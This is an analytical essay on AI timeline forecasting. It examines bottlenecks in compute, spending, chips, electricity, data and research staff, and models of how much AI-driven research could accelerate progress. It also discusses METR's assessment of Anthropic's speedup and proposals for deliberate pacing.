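Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval from fourfold to sixfold. Most of that growth comes from spending. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.5 times as much performance as a year earlier. Together, these rates would increase compute about 5.2-fold a year.

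The world's supply of AI chips has grown more slowly than training compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the total stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. Companies made up the difference partly by training for longer and partly by using a larger share of the world's chips, but they can't keep increasing either indefinitely.

Epoch AI finds that training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year. Runs of more than about nine months are a poor investment, because a developer who waited could start with better chips and algorithms and finish just as soon. On current trends, the longest runs will reach nine months around 2027. If runs then stop lengthening, a fivefold annual increase in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold (5 ÷ 1.4), unless developers add chips faster. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing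 capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year, which is close to 3.6-fold but well below fivefold.

Companies can keep increasing their share of the world's chips for somewhat longer. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If the top two companies have 20% today and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. From around 2030, the leading companies' compute could grow no faster than chip production. This limit would arrive sooner if four or five companies were competing for the remaining chips.

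A company can also shift chips it already has from other work to training, but it needs chips to serve customers too. A May 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* found that demand for tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to process them.

### Money

The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, expects that spending to rise another 75% in 2026. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that five companies now invest more than the whole world does in oil and natural gas production.

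The nearest limit on spending is how much the companies building AI data centers earn. According to a June 2026 finding listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. Beyond that point, they must borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. The IEA points out that the pace of construction then depends on market sentiment, including what investors expect AI to earn.

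The size of the economy is a more distant limit. Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute each year, spending must grow 2.7-fold annually for compute to quadruple. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, that means about $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, or around a sixth of current world output. Investors could pay for this only if AI had already begun to transform the economy.

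Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, gives a reason to expect a slowdown well before then. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so investors will probably scale up in steps and check the returns after each one. Each step takes longer than the last. A company can rent $30 million of chips almost at once and buy $1 billion of them in about half a year. A very large data center with its own power plant takes two to three years, and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. By this estimate, every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. The trend would produce a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but these delays would push it back to around 2035.

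The leading companies have not slowed yet. That estimate started from OpenAI's compute growing 2.2-fold a year, but in November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. This is only modest evidence against the lead-time argument, because the longest waits apply to projects larger than any yet finished.

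### Chips and memory

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

Benjamin Todd's *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours and updated in October 2026, explains why this rate could fall sharply. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips. Its most advanced production lines used to make mostly phone chips, so AI chip output could grow by displacing them, but AI chips now take up about half of that capacity. After one more doubling, output can grow only as fast as TSMC builds new factories. Those factories need lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon and come only from the Dutch company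 ASML.

Todd thinks that even with ASML working at full capacity, world chip production might grow by only 20% a year from 2029. With chips themselves improving by 30% a year, compute would grow by about 50% a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56), far slower than fivefold or even 2.5-fold growth. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on one industry analyst's remarks in an interview and a similar forecast by the AI Futures Project, and because ASML has never had customers with trillions of dollars to spend.

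AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. This memory is already scarce, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

### Electric power

Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the IEA projects 950 in 2030, about 3% of world demand. It expects consumption at AI-focused sites to triple over the same period, which is growth of 25% a year, half the 50% rate in 2025.

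The IEA has kept its outlook for 2030 close to the one it published in 2025, despite the boom in investment, because of supply bottlenecks. Its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines among them. Developers can build a gigawatt-scale data center in about two years, but it can't operate until it has power. Some American developers plan to generate their own power from natural gas. They would need 30–70% extra generating capacity to make the supply reliable, and they are waiting for the same scarce turbines.

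It is hard to say how much compute the IEA's projected 25% annual growth in electricity would support. OpenAI's computing power per watt of electrical capacity has risen by about a third each year as chips have become more efficient. At that rate, the projection would allow compute to grow about 1.7-fold a year. In 2025, though, the world's AI compute tripled while AI sites used only 50% more electricity. If that ratio held, the projection would support 2.5-fold growth, which is today's rate for new chips. Part of the difference between these estimates probably comes from chips that companies had bought but barely used by the end of the year.

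Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, and companies could pay two or three times as much for it, so high prices are unlikely to stop the buildout. Getting enough electricity is the harder problem. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips will use 4% or more of US electricity by 2028 if chip sales hold steady, so a further tenfold increase by 2030 would take 40% or more.

### Training data and research staff

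The usual rule for getting the most from a pretraining budget is to increase the amount of text with the square root of compute. Fivefold annual growth in pretraining compute therefore requires a little over twice as much text each year, which is faster than people produce new text. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that natural text will run out around 2029.

Reinforcement learning offers a way around the shortage of training data, because one model's solutions can be used to train the next once a program has checked them. 80,000 Hours thinks this largely solves the data problem for mathematics and programming. In other fields, checking is slower and less certain, and for some jobs AI might need years of records from real workplaces.

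The forum post also raises the concern that reinforcement learning may mostly bring out abilities the model already had from reading text. That has become harder to believe since October 2026, when AI solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. But mathematics is the field where checking works best, so success there is weak evidence about management or medicine.

Forecasters may adjust a date for data limits even when they cannot measure them. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) assumed that data improves in step with algorithms. In December 2025 the project's Eli Lifland moved a median arrival date for the automated coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, citing possible errors in the model and data bottlenecks that it left out.

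Staff numbers have grown quickly too. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 by March 2025. Each discovery makes the next harder to find, so keeping up a constant rate of algorithmic progress takes more and more researchers. 80,000 Hours expects the workforce to keep growing easily until the end of the decade, with growth slowing in the early 2030s as the supply of capable people runs short.

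| Input | Recent growth | Nearest limit | Estimated date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5-fold a year | Training runs reach nine months | About 2027 | Epoch AI |
| Leading companies' compute | About 4-fold a year | They already use most of the world's AI chips | About 2030 | Epoch AI |
| Capital spending | Up 75% in 2026 | Spending exceeds operating cash flow | Late 2026 | Epoch AI, IEA |
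| New AI chips | 2.5-fold a year | TSMC's factories and ASML's machines | From 2029 | 80,000 Hours |
| High-bandwidth memory | Demand exceeds supply | Current shortage | At least to the end of 2027 | IEA |
| Electricity at AI sites | Up 50% in 2025 | Grid connections, turbines, transformers | Now, easing after 2030 | IEA |
| Natural text | Need roughly doubles each year | Developers have used nearly all of it | About 2029 | *Slowdown After 2028* |
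| Research staff | Tenfold in about four years at OpenAI | Shortage of capable researchers | Early 2030s | 80,000 Hours |

These limits affect one another. A shortage of electricity, for instance, would leave chips idle and so relieve the shortage of chips. Most of the limits would slow growth rather than end it. Even if spending stopped rising, companies would keep adding chips to their stock for years, and the chips would keep improving.

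### AGI by about 2030, or slower progress

Todd, writing for 80,000 Hours, argues that because of these limits, if AGI doesn't arrive in the next five years, it will be less likely to arrive in the five after that than it was in the first five.

The argument first assumes that AI improves because developers apply more compute and better algorithms to it. The evidence so far supports this step better than the others. Todd lists four ways these inputs have produced progress: larger pretraining runs, reinforcement learning, letting models think for longer, and software that lets them act as agents.

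Todd claims that the inputs can keep growing at roughly their recent rates until at least 2028. Companies are already building the data centers for this, so the claim assumes only that they finish them and that no recession, war over Taiwan or sweeping regulation intervenes.

The next premise is that growth in both compute and staff will slow between about 2028 and 2032. The table lists several reasons to expect this, but the dates are estimates of when a bottleneck will limit growth if nobody finds a way around it, and companies with a lot of money at stake will be looking for one.

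Finally, the argument assumes that only AI could overcome these limits. By then it might earn enough to pay for its own expansion, or do enough research to make up for the shortage of researchers. Otherwise progress slows. Todd estimates that progress that once took two years would take three to five if only compute growth slowed, and five to seven if workforce growth also slowed.

If all of this is right, the *hazard rate* of AGI, the chance that it arrives in a given year if it hasn't already, peaks in the next few years and then declines. The decline may be gentler than the slogan "by 2030 or slower" suggests. Todd's very rough estimates are 40% for transformative AI within a few years, 30% for a medium scenario before 2036, and 30% for everything else. If "a few years" means by the end of 2029, the hazard rate is about 16% a year until then and about 11% a year from 2030 to 2035. On these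 numbers, a forecaster who reaches 2030 without AGI should expect it later than before, but should still give it about a 50% chance of arriving before 2036.

### Efficiency, revenue and faster research

The most common reply is that AI can advance without more chips because algorithms keep getting more efficient. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) estimates that each year hardware gives 1.5 times more compute per dollar, investment grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows about tenfold. If investment stopped growing, the other two factors would still cut the cost of a given AI workload at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

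This is a strong argument that today's abilities will become cheap, but a weaker one that new abilities will keep arriving on schedule. Effective compute would grow four- or fivefold a year instead of tenfold, and the threefold gain from algorithms came while researchers' compute for experiments was growing rapidly.

Another reply is that AI could fund its own growth. Trillions of dollars in revenue would let companies build much larger chip factories, since TSMC has spent only $150 billion on capital projects in the last five years. But very fast revenue growth usually slows as revenue gets larger. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* cites this as a reason to expect later dates, and notes that the annualized revenue of Nvidia, the main seller of AI chips, had grown by a roughly constant $20 billion each quarter since early 2023 rather than exponentially. Chip factories also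 take at least a few years to build, however much money is available. Revenue that arrives in 2029 would therefore pay for chips in the early 2030s, which would shorten a slowdown more than prevent it.

Research cycles could also become shorter. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 three months after o1. It probably applied more reinforcement learning to much the same design, and it didn't have to wait for a new data center. Todd observes that researchers have found a new source of progress every year or two, often just as an old one was running out. Construction can speed up as well. xAI completed its first Colossus data center in 122 days, when one to two years is normal. Some of the delays are therefore avoidable, but these examples aren't evidence that ASML can build machines several times faster, and the boost from reinforcement learning may be temporary.

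If AI takes over much of the research, cycles could shrink far more, though the amount would depend on whether the AI researchers still had to wait for compute to run their experiments.

### Time horizons when compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower compute growth would do to METR's trend. Their model has two parts. One says that the time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, the product of training compute *C* and an algorithmic multiplier *A*:

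*Y* = F(*A* × *C*)

The other describes how algorithms improve:

rate of change of *A* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *E* is the compute that researchers use for experiments. λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. With β above zero, a fixed amount of experimental compute gives smaller and smaller percentage gains. To keep improving algorithms at a constant rate, researchers need exponentially growing experimental compute. In the long run,

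growth rate of *A* = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of *E*.

Slower compute growth therefore hurts twice. Training runs grow more slowly, and the algorithms that would have made up for it improve more slowly too. If training and experimental compute grow together, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, and halving one halves the other. (A growth rate here means the reciprocal of a doubling time, so halving it turns fivefold growth a year into 2.2-fold, not 2.5-fold.)

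The proportional rule also requires F to be a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family share their algorithms but differ in training compute. If F is a power law, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points, and 95% after a correction for models that used their compute inefficiently. They estimate that ten times the compute with the same algorithms makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

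The fit is good, but the test is narrow. It covers two families, most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the line flattens slightly at the top. More importantly, the test holds algorithms fixed, so it can't show whether slower compute growth would slow algorithmic progress. That half of the model relies on economic theory and on the steady growth of both compute and horizons from 2019 to 2025.

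Whitfill and colleagues based a forecast on OpenAI's projection of its own compute spending, which follows the past trend until about 2028 and then slows. Starting from a seven-month doubling time, the forecast puts a horizon of one work month at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 under the simple trend. At 80% success, the delay is seven years, because more of the growth needed to reach that target falls in the slow period.

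The model assumes that only compute limits algorithmic research. Adding human researchers makes little difference. If their number keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, Whitfill and colleagues find that halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI that does the research would make a much larger difference. The model rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without additional compute, so its dates hold only until such a process begins.

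Recent data already fit the proportional rule poorly. The growth rate of METR's time horizon has nearly doubled since early 2025, but compute's growth rate has not. The boost from reinforcement learning and the change in METR's tasks may explain part of the mismatch, or AI may have started to contribute to research in a way the model leaves out.

If the rule holds from now on, the efficiency reply is much weaker. Suppose investment stops growing, so that new compute grows 1.5-fold a year instead of 3.75-fold. Algorithmic progress would slow in proportion, from threefold a year to about 1.4-fold. Effective compute would then grow about twofold a year, rather than the four- or fivefold implied by Genewein and colleagues' figures.

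### A slowdown at the end of 2028

An example shows which forecasts depend most on the inputs. It uses a threshold of 20,000 hours, or ten work years, purely to illustrate a demanding standard. Reaching that threshold from 27 hours in November 2026 takes 9.5 doublings. The example assumes that the horizon's growth rate halves at the end of 2028, so each later doubling takes twice as long.

| Doubling time until the end of 2028 | Date with no slowdown | Date if the growth rate then halves | Delay |
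|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | September 2029 | July 2030 | About nine months |
| 7 months | Mid-2032 | Late 2035 | About three and a half years |

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will have completed about seven of the doublings it needs by the end of 2028, with two and a half left. If it doubles every seven months, it will have completed 3.6, with nearly six left. Halving the growth rate doubles the remaining wait, so the delay equals the time that was left when the slowdown began.

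A slowdown therefore matters most for forecasts with later arrival dates. Anyone who expects AGI before 2029 can ignore ASML's production limits almost entirely, but someone who expects it in the mid-2030s has to consider them, because a bottleneck in 2028 could push the date into the 2040s.

A slowdown also widens disagreement between forecasters. In the example, their dates are less than three years apart without a slowdown and more than five years apart when the same slowdown applies to both, even though they agree about chips and power.

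The slowdown could be deeper than this. If compute growth fell from threefold a year to the 50% a year that Todd fears, the growth rate would drop by more than 60%. Under the proportional rule, two years of progress would then take more than five. That is close to Todd's estimate for a simultaneous slowdown in compute and staff, and longer than his estimate for compute alone.

### Deliberate limits

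Companies or governments could also decide to use less compute than they have, or to use their best models more slowly. A forecast has to assume something about these choices, even if only that nobody will make them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a small step of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes him calling the delay very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

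It may set Anthropic back considerably against its competitors while barely changing when AGI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, and most progress toward AGI in this model usually comes from software.

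Amodei also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and top-expert-dominating AI by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model and finds a delay of about four months for superintelligence. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates rely on the same forecasting model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

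Like the AI Futures Project's 2027 dates, Todd's scenario probabilities exclude a major pause. In December 2026, forecasters at the Swift Centre estimated a 19% chance that deliberate pacing would delay top-expert-dominating AI by a year or more. In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar combines their answers with the AI Futures Project's dates and finds that the median moves back by seven to nine months. The calculation treats pacing as equally likely whether AI is advancing quickly or slowly. That is doubtful, since rapid progress would leave less time to agree on limits but give more reason to want them.

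Governments could choose much longer delays. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed holding back superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Someone who expected governments to adopt that plan could accept every technical assumption behind the group's 2027 forecasts and still predict superintelligence more than a decade later.

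## Whether AI research by AI speeds up the growth

Limits on chips and power matter less if AI can do the research that makes software more efficient. Better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. This *research feedback loop* explains why the earliest AGI dates are so early. At the recent rate and with no extra feedback, METR's time horizon would reach one work year in the fall of 2028. With strong feedback, each step takes less time than the last, so AI could go from writing a company's code to running its research within months.

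A feedback loop doesn't necessarily cause runaway growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that almost any technology contributes to its own improvement, and that AI has long done so. The paper therefore focuses on *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress even if the number of human researchers, the amount of compute and all other outside inputs stop growing. Only this stronger kind of feedback would let AI overcome the hardware limits.

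### A growth equation for software

Most models of the loop adapt an equation that economists use to describe how research produces growth. Thomas Kwa gives a simple version in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026):

rate of change of *S* = *L*^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1−β)

- *S* is software efficiency, the algorithmic multiplier in effective compute.
- *L* is research labor, including the help that people get from AI.
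- *C* is compute for experiments.
- α measures how much extra labor helps. If α is 0.5, four times the labor doubles research output.
- ζ measures the same thing for compute.
- β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, software that is four times as efficient takes twice the research output to improve by another 1%.

This is the equation that Whitfill and colleagues used to study a compute slowdown, with labor, *L*, added. AI affects the result through *L*. Kwa assumes that people work only on the tasks AI can't yet do, and that AI finishes its own tasks so quickly that nobody waits for them. If AI has automated a fraction *f* of the tasks, labor therefore rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *f*). This factor, the *uplift*, is how many times faster people work with AI than without it. Automating half of the tasks gives an uplift of 2x, 90% gives 10x, and 99% gives 100x,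 so the last few tasks add more to the uplift than all the others together.

### When progress accelerates without more hardware

Suppose AI does all the research and the company adds no more chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so labor grows in proportion to *S*. Putting this into the equation and dividing by *S* gives

growth rate of *S* ∝ *S*^(α − β).

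Progress accelerates if α is greater than β, meaning that the extra labor from each improvement outweighs the extra difficulty of finding the next one. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(β − α) times as long as the one before. If α exceeds β by 0.15, each doubling is about 10% shorter than the last. If α is smaller than β, each doubling takes longer, even though AI does all the work. Full automation is therefore not enough for self-sustaining acceleration, although *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that some writers have assumed it is.

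*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar condition as a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. Above 1, the effects of each improvement compound from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they fade. This threshold doesn't correspond to any particular level of AI ability. A company could pass it before anyone sees progress accelerate, and rapid progress doesn't prove that it has.

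Kwa's parameter ranges put α between about 0.1 and 0.35 and β between 0.3 and 1. Near the middle, at 0.2 and 0.65, each doubling on fixed hardware takes more than a third longer than the last. α exceeds β only in a small corner of the ranges. Kwa's α is low because research needs compute for experiments as well as ideas, which is the most common objection to a runaway loop. A thousand extra AI researchers don't help much if they are all waiting for the same chips. Compute is a stricter limit still in the AI Futures Project's larger model, which treats labor and compute as slight complements, so even unlimited labor would produce only limited progress on fixed compute.

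The usual reply is that better AI would also choose better experiments. The AI Futures Project uses the term *research taste* for skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. If taste improves so that each experiment yields *S*^τ times as much progress, the condition for acceleration becomes α + τ > β. At the middle values, τ would have to exceed 0.45, which means each tenfold gain in software efficiency would have to make AI's experiments more than 2.8 times as productive.

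The project's December 2025 model divides the automation of AI research into three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, which lets a company run experiments sooner. In the second, AI's research taste rises to the level of the best human researcher, and in the third, AI improves itself without human help. Faster coding helps less as compute for experiments runs short, and the fastest runs of the model depend on taste alone. In other runs, the speedup fades until the company gets more chips. The project's forecast dates are among the earliest, but with Eli Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within a year and a 43% chance within three years.

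The date also depends heavily on how much AI helps with research before it has automated everything. The group's median for full automation of coding was three to five years later in the December model than in the model behind "AI 2027", mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of this early help. The change in modeling moved the date more than all the new evidence since April 2025 had. In August 2026 they also slowed the later stages, because a company gets the full benefit of a new algorithm only after training a model with it.

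### From coding uplift to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project also published a much simpler calculation in August, which it considers the best simple way to date an automated coder. It starts from the uplift that AI gives to software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1x means no help at all, so the quantity to extrapolate is uplift minus 1, the extra work that AI adds. If this grows exponentially, then

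time to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)).

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20x for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028.

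| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Doublings | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 4.25 | November 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 5.0 | September 2028 |

Raising the required uplift from 20x to 32x, the figure from the group's full model, delays the forecast date by only four months. This is an advantage over the time horizon, whose threshold is very uncertain. Most of the uncertainty is about how much AI helps today. The date changes by 20 months depending on whether the true uplift in August was 1.2x or 4x.

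Kwa's model gives a reason to expect exponential growth in uplift minus 1. It assumes that the automated fraction *f* follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows:

*f* = σ(*v* × (log *E* − log *E*₀))

*E* is effective compute, *E*₀ is the level at which AI can do half of the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly automation follows from greater ability. Since uplift is 1 ÷ (1 − *f*), the formula simplifies to

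uplift − 1 = (*E* ÷ *E*₀)^*v*.

Uplift minus 1 grows exponentially as long as effective compute does. In the AI Futures Project's full model, the doubling time gradually shortens because AI eventually does every coding task, rather than only approaching full automation.

### Near-full automation around 2032

Kwa's own forecast, from February 2026, is later, with a median date of 2032 for automating 99% of AI research and development. But the model starts from an uplift of 1.33x to 2x in January 2026, close to Kokotajlo's estimate for August.

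Part of the difference comes from the choice of milestone, since 99% automation means an uplift of 100x rather than 20x. The rest comes mostly from how fast uplift grows. Kwa assumes that software efficiency grows fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. With Kwa's range for *v*, this implies that uplift minus 1 doubles every five to 14 months. At about nine months per doubling, near the middle of that range, uplift would reach 20x around the end of 2029. Growth in compute and staff then slows in the model, which delays the rise from 20x to 100x.

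The two forecasts also cover different work. The AI Futures Project's 20x figure applies only to coding, while Kwa treats coding and research judgment as one skill. A company could therefore have an automated coder well before 99% of its research is automated.

Kwa deliberately made conservative assumptions: AI never automates the last tasks, can't make up for a shortage of one kind of work by doing more of another, and never develops better research taste than people have. Most runs still end with 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. In the model, growing compute and steady automation are therefore enough to produce extremely capable AI without any runaway loop.

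Kwa thinks that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. This seems too confident, because the parameter values are educated guesses and Kwa's ranges for them are fairly narrow. Raising β to 0.9 moves the date only to 2034, but combining a high β with slow automation moves it past 2036. The two could easily occur together, since the experiments that are hard to automate may also be the ones that yield the hardest discoveries.

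### What developers report and what trials measure

Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time relies heavily on surveys of Anthropic's staff. Their median estimate of coding uplift was 1.25x in September 2025, and the geometric mean of their estimates was 4x in April 2026. Uplift minus 1 apparently rose twelvefold in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the new model in the April survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

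If staff always overstate uplift minus 1 by the same factor, the error doesn't affect the doubling time. But the two surveys aren't directly comparable, because the September respondents were among the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the two figures are different kinds of average. In a review published in May, METR (2026) concluded that a survey in an Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and their framing could have influenced the answers.

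METR also had direct evidence that developers misjudge their own speed. In an early 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them faster. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown was fairly clear.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers refused to join the follow-up trial, which began in August 2025, because they didn't want to do any tasks without AI. The trial therefore probably lost the people whom AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

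In the data that remained, AI reduced task times by about 18% for developers from the first trial and 4% for new recruits, or uplifts of roughly 1.2x and 1.04x, the low values in the table above. Neither result rules out zero effect. METR thought AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but it called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*). The trial gives good reason to distrust self-reports, but it doesn't reliably estimate the uplift from models released since.

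Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Kwa (2026) nevertheless argues that it implies an uplift above 2x for researchers from coding agents alone. The reasoning resembles the growth equation. If code has an exponent of one-third in a researcher's output, for example, eight times as much code doubles the output. The argument assumes that the extra code is as good and as concise as the old. Other METR researchers disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

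Individual speed is also a poor guide to the speed of a whole company. If AI makes coding four times faster and nothing else changes, other steps, such as waiting for a training run or deciding what to try, soon limit the project's pace. Redwood Research's April 2026 article *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* therefore proposes a stricter test. AI gives a fourfold *serial labor acceleration* if it is as useful to the company as having all its technical employees do everything four times faster, including meetings, reading and thinking. According to the article, Anthropic was very unlikely to have reached that level.

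### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR looked at whether Anthropic's models were improving faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the work. METR didn't ask to try the company's unreleased models.

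METR published its assessment on November 5. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A rate 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. However, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

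When METR included models from all developers, the estimate dropped to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic could also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025. However, the newest unreleased models continue the steeper trend, which makes a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. An estimate published before these models were added was about 1.7, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

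METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. In the interviews, one researcher described trying far more ideas because each no longer took a day or two to program, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

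Most of AI's contribution so far seems to come from helping people. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". In informal polls in October, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

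Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment. METR says the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

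The published scores give fair evidence that Anthropic sped up, though how much is very uncertain. METR's reasons for attributing 80% of the speedup to AI are redacted, so outsiders have to trust its judgment on the point that matters most for the feedback loop. Anthropic's private figures give that judgment some support. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2, but METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

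### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses METR's estimate to work out how large the researchers' speedup must be.

Training compute is growing no faster than before, so software has to supply all the extra growth in effective compute. If software used to contribute half of that growth, it must now improve three times as fast for the total rate to double (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If it used to contribute two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to two to three times because both METR's estimate and AI's share of it are uncertain.

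Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labor and compute matter equally, α and ζ are both 0.5, and research output rises with the square root of labor. With the same compute, doubling research output takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times.

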